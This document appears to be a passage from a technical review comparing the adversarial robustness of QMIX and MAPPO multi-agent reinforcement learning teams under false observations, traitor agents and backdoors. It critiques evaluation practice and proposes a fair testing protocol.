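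If the explanation is right, more noise should make MADDPG more robust to disturbed actions, at least up to a point. But in Li and colleagues' tests, the best amount of noise varied between tasks. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because strong noise also damages the policy, which could cancel out any benefit. A clearer test would compare MADDPG teams with similar clean scores under action disturbances alone.

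The StarCraft results don't support extending this reasoning to value decomposition. If QMIX agents keep taking random actions until the end of training, they too learn among unreliable teammates, so they should handle a traitor better than MAPPO agents. But MAPPO did better in BLAST, and it had a small average lead when the interaction-breaking study combined noisy observations with random actions.

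Occasional random actions are probably too mild to prepare a team for a traitor. In the game with S and H, suppose agent 2 has learned to pick 1 but takes a random action 5% of the time, so it picks 2 in 2.5% of steps. The team's average reward is then 9.75 for S and 5.975 for H, so agent 1 still picks S, and a traitor still reduces the reward to 0. Noise at this level discourages only risks that were barely worth taking. Agents trained with it also never encounter a teammate that sabotages them for a whole game.

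A larger entropy bonus also helped MAPPO and HAPPO on average. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more visit more of the situations a disturbance might put them in. That would help against any kind of attack, and it may explain the benefit of exploration better than practice with noisy teammates does.

### Choices between nearly equal values

A greedy QMIX agent switches actions as soon as its two highest action values swap order, while a MAPPO agent that samples its actions only shifts their probabilities. QMIX may therefore be more fragile wherever those two values are close.

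Guo and colleagues, a different team from MARLSafe's, designed a defence for QMIX around this weakness in 2023. They add a penalty to the training loss. For a single agent and observation $o$, it is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\tilde{o} \in B(o)}\ \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q(\tilde{o}, a) - Q(\tilde{o}, a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the agent's best action on the true observation, and $B(o)$ is the set of false observations the attacker may show it. The inner part finds the false observation on which another action comes closest to $a^*$, or overtakes it by the most. The penalty stops shrinking once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ on every observation in $B(o)$.

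If close values are accurate, however, a single mistake does little harm, since a gap of 0.1 means that the team loses only 0.1 by choosing wrongly. The gap counts only one mistake, because each value assumes that the team acts well from the next step on, so repeated mistakes add up. An attacker who causes a loss of 0.2 in each of 60 steps takes away 12 of the 20 points in a StarCraft battle. Inaccurate values are a bigger problem, because the real loss may then be much larger than the gap.

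It's also unclear that MAPPO avoids the problem. In an idealised one-step choice between two actions, with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.01, MAPPO's best policy has a logit gap equal to the difference in reward divided by 0.01. A reward difference of 0.2 therefore produces a gap of 20. This large gap doesn't in itself make the choice harder to flip, because it reaches zero exactly where the two actions become equally good, as does the gap between accurate values. If a MAPPO agent and a value-based agent had both learned perfectly and acted greedily, the same false observation would flip both agents' choices.

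Close action values could therefore explain a difference between the families only through imperfect learning or the rule for choosing actions. Making MAPPO act greedily in the same test would show how much of its lead in robustness comes from sampling. Measuring the smallest change that makes each agent switch actions, across many moments of play, would show whether QMIX agents switch after smaller changes than MAPPO agents do.

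### More training data

Papoudakis and colleagues trained MAPPO and other algorithms that learn only from recent games for ten times as many steps as VDN, QMIX and MADDPG, which reuse stored games. In StarCraft, that was 40 million steps against 4 million. If a battle lasted 60 steps, MAPPO would play about 670,000 battles and QMIX about 67,000. They call this fair because MAPPO can't keep learning from old games and a simulator can produce new ones quickly.

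*Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) still follows this convention, giving some algorithms 20 million steps and others 2 million. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) instead gives every algorithm the same number of steps within each task.

Giving MAPPO ten times the data could distort a comparison of robustness, even though it may be a fair way to compare clean performance. A team that has played ten times as many battles has met more odd situations, such as a teammate dying early or wandering off, so its networks may respond sensibly to a wider range of observations. Part of MAPPO's advantage would then come from the training schedule rather than the algorithm. CuDA2 used roughly this ratio, and MARLSafe may have too, since it kept EPyMARL's settings.

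If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when QMIX trains for longer. But in the best available check, Andam and colleagues' StarCraft attack still tended to harm QMIX more after about 20 million training steps, which is evidence against it, at least as a full explanation.

Longer training doesn't always make a team more robust. In Li and colleagues' study, robustness kept changing after clean performance had levelled off. The number of steps also doesn't show how often an algorithm learns from each one. QMIX reuses stored games many times, including some from earlier in training, when the agents explored more. Its 4 million steps may therefore contain more variety than 4 million steps of recent MAPPO games.

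### Evidence from single agents

Single-agent reinforcement learning also divides into methods that learn values and methods that adjust a policy directly, but it has no mixer and no critic with team-wide information. If value-based agents are more fragile there too, the cause is likely to be more basic than either of these components.

An early comparison suggested that policy gradient methods are less fragile than value-based ones. Huang and colleagues attacked programs trained on four Atari games with DQN, A3C and TRPO, all using the same network architecture. DQN is the value-based method behind QMIX's agent networks, while A3C and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) are policy gradient methods. FGSM harmed all three, often halving the score with a change of 0.001 per pixel, but DQN was the most susceptible, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

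Huang and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm may matter because it affects which situations an agent meets, and so which features its network learns to rely on. But their experiments don't rule out other explanations. DQN acted greedily while A3C and TRPO sampled their actions, and the attack on DQN depended on a softmax temperature the researchers had to choose. They also attacked only the best-performing agents, at most three for each game and algorithm and sometimes just one. Gradient masking could also have protected A3C and TRPO.

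Newer results don't confirm the pattern. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested DQN, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), a method that trains an actor with the help of a critic and, like DQN, reuses stored experience. The two tasks were landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. They used three gradient attacks: FGSM, the multi-step PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the most influential features. Each score below combines the rewards at budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divides by the clean result, so 1 means no loss. None of these agents had a defence:

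| Task | Algorithm | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Lander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Lander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Motorway | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Motorway | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Motorway | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

PPO has the highest scores on the lander, but Mohan and colleagues warn against reading them as robustness. PPO had learned the task badly, with a best average training reward of 122.5 compared with DQN's 273.4, and small disturbances sometimes improved its landings by accident. A weak agent's performance has less room to fall, as with the team that settled for H1.

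PPO's perfect scores on the motorway are suspicious for another reason. Mohan and colleagues also tested six defences that alter the observations before the agent receives them. Some of these cut SAC's score to between 0.15 and 0.32, but PPO stayed at exactly 1.000 with every defence and every attack. The simplest explanation is that the PPO agent drove the same way whatever it observed, so false observations had no effect on it even though it had not learned to handle them.

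Whether DQN or SAC is less fragile depends on the attack. On the lander, SAC lost less than DQN under FGSM but much more under PGD. The two agents also faced different conditions. SAC controlled the engines continuously, and its attacker had a limit on the total change instead of on the change to each feature. A limit on the total is stricter than a per-feature limit of the same number, which makes SAC's heavy loss under PGD more striking. The benchmark appears to use one trained agent per task and algorithm, so luck in training could account for any of these differences.

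These studies are most relevant to false observations, because a QMIX or MAPPO agent also uses a network to turn its own observations into actions. But the results may not transfer, partly because the inputs differ in size. Atari programs receive thousands of pixels, the lander has eight features and a StarCraft agent may have about a hundred. In a team, a fooled agent can also mislead its teammates, or they may make up for its mistakes. The studies don't include teammates, so they can't show which family is more robust to a traitor.

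## Why can published robustness results not be compared directly, and what would a fair test need?

Researchers could check several explanations for MAPPO's lead by pooling results from different studies, but those studies rarely measure the same thing. For example, in *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) turned two, three or four members of a trained StarCraft team into traitors that share what they observe. The researchers attacked only MAPPO teams, and their main score is the reward the traitors earned.

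On the map 8m, the traitors earned 13.68 points when there were two of them and 17.07 when there were four. The best of five earlier attacks, in which the traitors don't share observations, earned 13.29 and 16.86. Sharing seems to help the traitors slightly, but the scores don't show how often the team won, with or without traitors. The traitors' reward can't be the team's reward with the sign reversed, because SMAC's team reward is never negative and the traitors' scores are all positive. Niu and colleagues don't give its formula, so readers can't convert 13.68 points into a win rate and compare it with the results of MARLSafe or BLAST.

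Niu and colleagues call the benchmark they use "SMAC II", which can be confused with SMACv2, a different benchmark with random armies and starting positions. They cite the original SMAC from 2019, and 8m, MMM and 1c3s5z are original SMAC maps.

The attack could also work on QMIX, since the traitors learn with their own networks and need the team's normal policy only to pretend to be loyal. But the paper's theoretical definition of stealth would not work, because it divides by the KL divergence between the traitor's behaviour and normal behaviour, which becomes infinite when a traitor takes an action that a greedy QMIX agent would never take.

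The main studies of ordinary, undefended teams differ in almost every column of this table:

| Study | Algorithms attacked | Agents attacked | Main score | Independently trained teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLSafe | QMIX, MAPPO | All, or one traitor | Win rate | Apparently one |
| CuDA2 | VDN, QMIX, MAPPO | One added traitor | Win-rate curves | Five runs, perhaps of the traitor only |
| BLAST | VDN, QMIX, MAPPO | One agent with a backdoor | Win rate | Not stated |
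| Andam and colleagues | MAPPO, some QMIX | All | Reward | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues | MADDPG, MAPPO, HAPPO | All, or one | Reward | Five |
| Niu and colleagues | MAPPO | Two to four traitors | Traitors' reward | Apparently one |

### How the score can reverse a ranking

Suppose algorithm A wins 95% of its games normally and 60% under attack, while algorithm B wins 75% and 55%:

| Score | A | B | Better |
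|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked win rate | 60% | 55% | A |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 20 points | B |
| Share of clean performance retained | 63% | 73% | B |

One paper could call A more robust because it wins more often under attack, and another could call B more robust because its win rate drops less, without either making a mistake. A is the better team to choose however often attacks happen, because it wins more games both with and without an attack.

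The drop is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes agents fragile. But B starts from a lower clean win rate, so its smaller drop may only reflect its weaker play. Matching the two algorithms' clean win rates avoids the argument over which score to use, because all three scores would then rank them the same way.

### What a budget of 0.05 means

An attack budget doesn't tell readers how large an attack is unless the study also gives the scale of the observations. Suppose the distance to an enemy, on SMAC's scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.2. Some training code divides each feature by its standard deviation before passing it to the network. If the attacker adds 0.05 after this step, the distance changes by only 0.01 on the original scale. If the attacker adds 0.05 before it, the distance changes by the full 0.05. When two algorithms process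 observations differently, the same budget can produce attacks of different sizes.

The type of limit can also differ between algorithms. RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues' library for testing single agents, by default limits the change to each feature when actions are discrete. When actions are continuous, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Shifting all 96 features of a Stalker's observation by 0.05 produces a change of length about 0.49, so a limit of 0.05 on the length is almost ten times stricter. If researchers used these defaults to compare QMIX on discrete actions with MADDPG on continuous actions, MADDPG would get a much easier test.

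### Which team, which agent and which map

Two QMIX teams may have been trained very differently. CuDA2's QMIX teams trained for about 2 million steps, and Andam and colleagues' StarCraft teams trained for about 20 million. In the interaction-breaking study, Lee and colleagues started from a QMIX model that had trained for 1 million steps, then trained every team for another 10 million. Even if two studies used the same attack, any of these training choices could make their QMIX results differ.

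Unequal tuning also makes published results hard to compare. Lee and colleagues searched for the best number of agents to attack when training their own defence, and found that one worked best on 2s3z, while up to four still worked on 8m. Such a search is sensible, but it favours the tuned method unless the other methods get a similar search.

Researchers also change the attacks they borrow from other papers. Niu and colleagues extended attacks designed for one traitor by letting several traitors act independently. On one map, an attack called AMI earned 18.28 points with three traitors but only 17.64 with four. The researchers suggest that the traitors interfered with each other. Anyone who tested a team against AMI with four traitors might conclude that the team was robust when the attack had actually become weaker.

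The choice of attacked agent can matter as much as the attack. On MMM, one unit is a Medivac, which heals the others, so losing it has a different effect from losing a Marine. Even among identical Marines, one may always start at the front. A QMIX team may depend most on one Marine and a MAPPO team on another, so attacking the agent with the same number in both could hit the most important Marine in only one of them.

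Altered maps have a similar effect. MARLSafe's 11m adds a Marine to the weaker side of a standard map, CuDA2 adds a seventh Marine after training, and one of the maps in Niu and colleagues' study seems to give the team six Zealots against five. An extra unit lets the team make more mistakes and still win, so results on these maps don't apply to the standard versions.

### Which version of the team

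Training produces many versions of a team, and researchers have to choose one to attack. They may take the last version, the one that scored best without an attack, or the one that did best under attack. These versions can differ a good deal in robustness. Li and colleagues found that robustness can keep changing after performance without attacks has levelled off.

Research on single agents shows that the way scores are reported can reverse a ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined DER and CURL, two algorithms for learning Atari games quickly. Published scores had put CURL ahead, but CURL's score was a maximum over several measurements, while the usual practice is to average scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in CURL's way, DER's score rose far above CURL's published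 one, and their own comparison of the two algorithms strongly favoured DER.

A robustness test can go wrong in the same way if a researcher picks the best-looking version of one algorithm's team and the final version of the other's. A version picked for its score under attack may also only have been lucky against the attacks in the test. Testing it in new games removes that luck, and testing it against new attackers shows whether its robustness carries over.

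### What few seeds cost

Suppose a researcher trains five teams with each algorithm, and the attacked win rates of teams trained with the same algorithm have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the algorithms' averages extends this far on either side:

$$t\, s\, \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.306 \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 22 \text{ points}$$

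Here $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of teams per algorithm, and $t$ is a multiplier that allows for estimating the spread from so few teams. A attacked at 60% and B at 55% would give a difference of 5 points with an interval from −17 to 27, so either algorithm could be well ahead. More teams narrow the interval slowly:

| Teams per algorithm | 95% interval on the difference |
|---|---|
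| 3 | ±34 points |
| 5 | ±22 points |
| 10 | ±14 points |
| 20 | ±10 points |
| 70 | ±5 points |

These figures assume that the researcher measures each team's win rate exactly. With only 32 games per team and win rates near 50%, luck in the games widens the interval for five teams to about ±25 points. Playing ten times as many games brings it back to about ±22, while training ten teams and playing 32 games with each brings it to about ±16. So once each team has played a few dozen games, training more teams is a better use of computing time than playing more games.

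The worst mistake is to treat every game as independent evidence. Five teams with 32 games each give 160 games per algorithm, and a calculation that ignored which team played each game would give an interval of about ±11 points, less than half the correct ±25.

Some published spreads may also be too small because the teams weren't trained from scratch for each seed. Niu and colleagues trained a MAPPO policy on each map, froze it and used it for all later experiments. Their five seeds therefore seem to vary only the attackers, and the small spreads in their table, often below 0.2 points, don't show how much MAPPO teams differ. Lee and colleagues continued training from a pretrained QMIX model. If all five seeds started from the same model, the resulting teams may be more alike than five teams trained from scratch.

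### How researchers evaluate teams without attacks

Most research on evaluation practice concerns clean performance, but robustness studies train the same teams and have the same problems. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2022. About a third gave no measure of uncertainty. On several SMAC maps, win rates for QMIX, the most popular algorithm, differed greatly between papers.

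Published win rates for undisturbed QMIX teams vary on the map MMM2. Different game versions and training times explain some of this variation, but the win rates still differ when these and every other reported detail match, so something unreported must have affected the results. Without consistent win rates for undisturbed teams, readers can't compare the papers' QMIX teams under attack either.

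The choice of maps can also decide the winner. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, in which QMIX beat VDN across 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, two for each level of difficulty, QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, and researchers testing robustness also choose the attacks and budgets. A researcher who made these choices after seeing the results could probably find a combination that favoured either family.

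Their proposed protocol sets these defaults:

- Train each algorithm ten times on each task, for 2 million steps if it reuses stored experience and 20 million if it doesn't.
- Play 32 test games every 10,000 steps.
- Choose the best version found during training and play another 320 games with it.
- Report both reward and win rate, with 95% confidence intervals.
- Give every algorithm the same computing budget for tuning, and publish all settings, code and raw results.

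Most of this would suit a robustness study, except for the unequal training times, which could affect robustness. Choosing the version with the best clean score is reasonable if the researcher does it for every algorithm, but it doesn't find the most robust version.

Evaluation practice has been slow to improve. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that QMIX's win rates still varied widely, except on easy maps such as 8m. The share of papers that stated the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022.

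Singh and colleagues also report that the share of papers showing a measure of spread went from 33.8% to 31%. These may instead be the shares showing no such measure, since Gorsane and colleagues found that about a third of the older papers showed none. The change is small either way. MAPPO appeared in only 16% of the newer papers, which helps explain why so few studies compare the two families.

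### Combining results across maps

Agarwal and colleagues studied how much luck affects average scores. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to simulate smaller studies. They needed about 50 to 100 runs to get a reasonably precise estimate of the median score across games, a common summary. Most published studies used three to ten runs.

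They recommend two tools for small studies. A stratified bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by randomly redrawing runs within each task, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the overall score thousands of times. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of all the results, which makes it less sensitive to luck than the median. They also suggest calculating an interval for the difference between two algorithms when their separate intervals overlap, because overlap doesn't prove that the algorithms are equal.

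The interquartile mean, however, is a poor main score for robustness. Suppose a study attacks five teams on each of four maps, and all five teams on one map lose every game. Those five zeros are the lowest quarter of the 20 results, so the interquartile mean excludes them. A team that collapses on one map in four would look as robust as one that never collapses. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profiles avoid this because they show the share of results above every possible score. Reporting a plain average for each map, along with the worst map, would also reveal the collapse.

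### The clean ranking keeps changing

MAPPO's lead under attack is harder to interpret because researchers don't agree on how it compares with QMIX without an attack. The published ranking has changed several times, often because someone improved the settings of one algorithm. Li and colleagues note that the paper that popularised MAPPO greatly improved on EPyMARL's results by optimising the implementation. They add that PyMARL2, a retuned version of QMIX's code library, then achieved state-of-the-art results on SMAC with QMIX.

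The ranking changed again on SMACv2. Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO for 10 million steps, with three seeds each, and QMIX did better on most maps. Its lead was large on two Protoss maps and small elsewhere. But MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended, so it might have caught up given more time.

A robustness test that uses old QMIX settings and new MAPPO settings therefore compares two stages of tuning as well as two algorithms. Retuning may make a team more or less robust, but nobody seems to have tested this by attacking the old and new versions of QMIX side by side.

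### Winning almost without observations

MAPPO agents that receive only their identity number and the timestep can win on 2s3z. Ellis and colleagues ran the same test on other SMAC maps, some of them with QMIX as well, and the outcome varied widely:

| Result without observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| At least one algorithm still won often | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m, MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg |
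| Neither algorithm learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z |

The finding that some maps can be won almost without observations is therefore sound, but it doesn't hold for all of SMAC. Ellis and colleagues trained the restricted teams separately, so an ordinary team may still use its observations even where it could manage without them. MARLSafe's QMIX team must have done so on 2s3z, since small false observations made it lose most of its games.

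They also tried to predict QMIX's learned team value from the timestep alone. For most of the game, the typical error was 5–10% of the average value. This shows that games on a given map unfold in much the same way. It is weaker evidence about the agents' choices, because the difference in value between an agent's best and second-best actions may be smaller than 5% of the team value.

Memorised moves could still make a team look robust. Suppose one team has learned to attack whichever enemy seems weakest, while another has learned to move forward for ten steps and then shoot enemy 3. Both win every normal game. False health readings would confuse only the first team, but the second might lose if its units started somewhere else or if one of them became a traitor.

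SMAC's list of available actions could also hide the effect of false observations. The game gives each agent this list, and shooting an enemy appears on it only when that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues believe that this encourages agents to favour shooting and rely on the list to rule it out when no enemy is near. An attacker who falsifies only the observations leaves the list correct, so an agent that shoots whenever the list allows it would keep fighting fairly well, however false its observations were.

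A researcher can test for memorised moves by recording an agent's observations in one game and replaying them to the same agent at the same timesteps in another. If the team still wins, either the agents don't need accurate observations or the two games were nearly identical. Repeating the test with random starting positions would distinguish between these explanations. SMACv2 provides such positions, and teams that received no observations failed on all of its maps.

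### The available software

No single package described in these studies offers attacks on both families ready to use. The following three are the easiest to compare:

| Tool | Algorithms | Attacks | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPyMARL | VDN, QMIX, MAPPO, MADDPG and others | None of its own | StarCraft, foraging, warehouse and particle tasks |
| adv_marl_benchmark | MADDPG, MAPPO, HAPPO | 13 disturbances to observations, actions and the environment | Robot hands, quadrotors, traffic, voltage control |
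| RoAd-RL | DQN, PPO, SAC, for single agents | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | Lander and motorway tasks |

EPyMARL is the best starting point because it trains both families, and MARLSafe showed that researchers can add attacks to it. The alternative is to add QMIX to adv_marl_benchmark, the code from Li and colleagues' study. They write that new algorithms are easy to add, and QMIX could run on the three traffic tasks.

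RoAd-RL would take more work to adapt, because its interface turns one observation into one action and a team has several agents. Its scoring methods would still be worth copying. It measures reward at several budgets, calculates the area under the resulting curve and can report the average of the worst outcomes.

Li and colleagues also mention Robust Gymnasium and RRLS, which they describe as code for testing the robustness of single-agent and multi-agent reinforcement learning. They don't list the algorithms that either includes, so a researcher would need to check for VDN, QMIX and MAPPO before relying on them.

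### A fair test

A fair test of QMIX and MAPPO could use three SMACv2 maps with five units on each side, one for each type of army. Random starting positions prevent the agents from relying on memorised moves. The larger maps with unequal armies would be a bad choice because both algorithms rarely win there even without an attack. A foraging task would test whether the result holds outside StarCraft. The researcher should publish the list of tasks, attacks and scores before running anything.

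1. **Train comparable teams.** Give both algorithms the same network size, the same number of tuning trials and the same computing time for tuning. Then train ten teams with each algorithm on each map, from scratch and for the same number of steps.
2. **Match clean performance.** Save every team at regular intervals. Attack the first version that reaches an agreed clean win rate, well below 100%, and also the final version. The matched versions avoid disputes over scores, while the final versions show what a user would get. New games should confirm that the chosen versions really match.
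3. **Fix how the agents act.** Switch off QMIX's random actions. Test MAPPO with greedy actions and again with sampled actions.
4. **Set budgets on the original observations.** Apply every change before any rescaling, with the same limit on each feature. Measure the win rate at budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, because the two algorithms' curves may cross.
5. **Use several attackers for each team.** Include random noise, a gradient attack adapted to each algorithm, a learned observation attacker and a traitor. Train each learned attacker three times with the same method and time limit, keep the most harmful one and measure its effect in new games.
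6. **Attack every agent in turn.** Report the average result and the worst one. For comparison, replace the traitor with a unit that stands still, and run the test with recorded observations.
7. **Count teams, not games.** Calculate one result for each team and attack, then estimate the difference between the algorithms from those results. Show each map separately and publish the result for every team.

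The learned attackers would take up most of the computing time. Three maps, two algorithms and ten seeds give 60 final teams. Each team would need 15 training runs for the traitors, three for each of the five agents, and another 45 to do the same for the learned observation attacker at three of the budgets. That makes 3,600 attackers, not counting the matched versions. For comparison, Li and colleagues reported 82,620 evaluations, which at 27 per team corresponds to 3,060 trained teams.

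A smaller laboratory could use fewer budgets or maps, but should keep the ten seeds. Faster simulators would also help. Singh and colleagues point to environments written in JAX, a programming library that can run both the game and the training on graphics cards.

If the spread between teams were again 15 points, ten teams per algorithm would give an interval of about ±14 points on one map. That would be enough to confirm a gap as large as MARLSafe's 31 or 56 points under false observations, but not BLAST's gaps of 12 to 14 points. Averaging over all three maps would narrow the interval to about ±8 points, enough to confirm a gap of BLAST's size.
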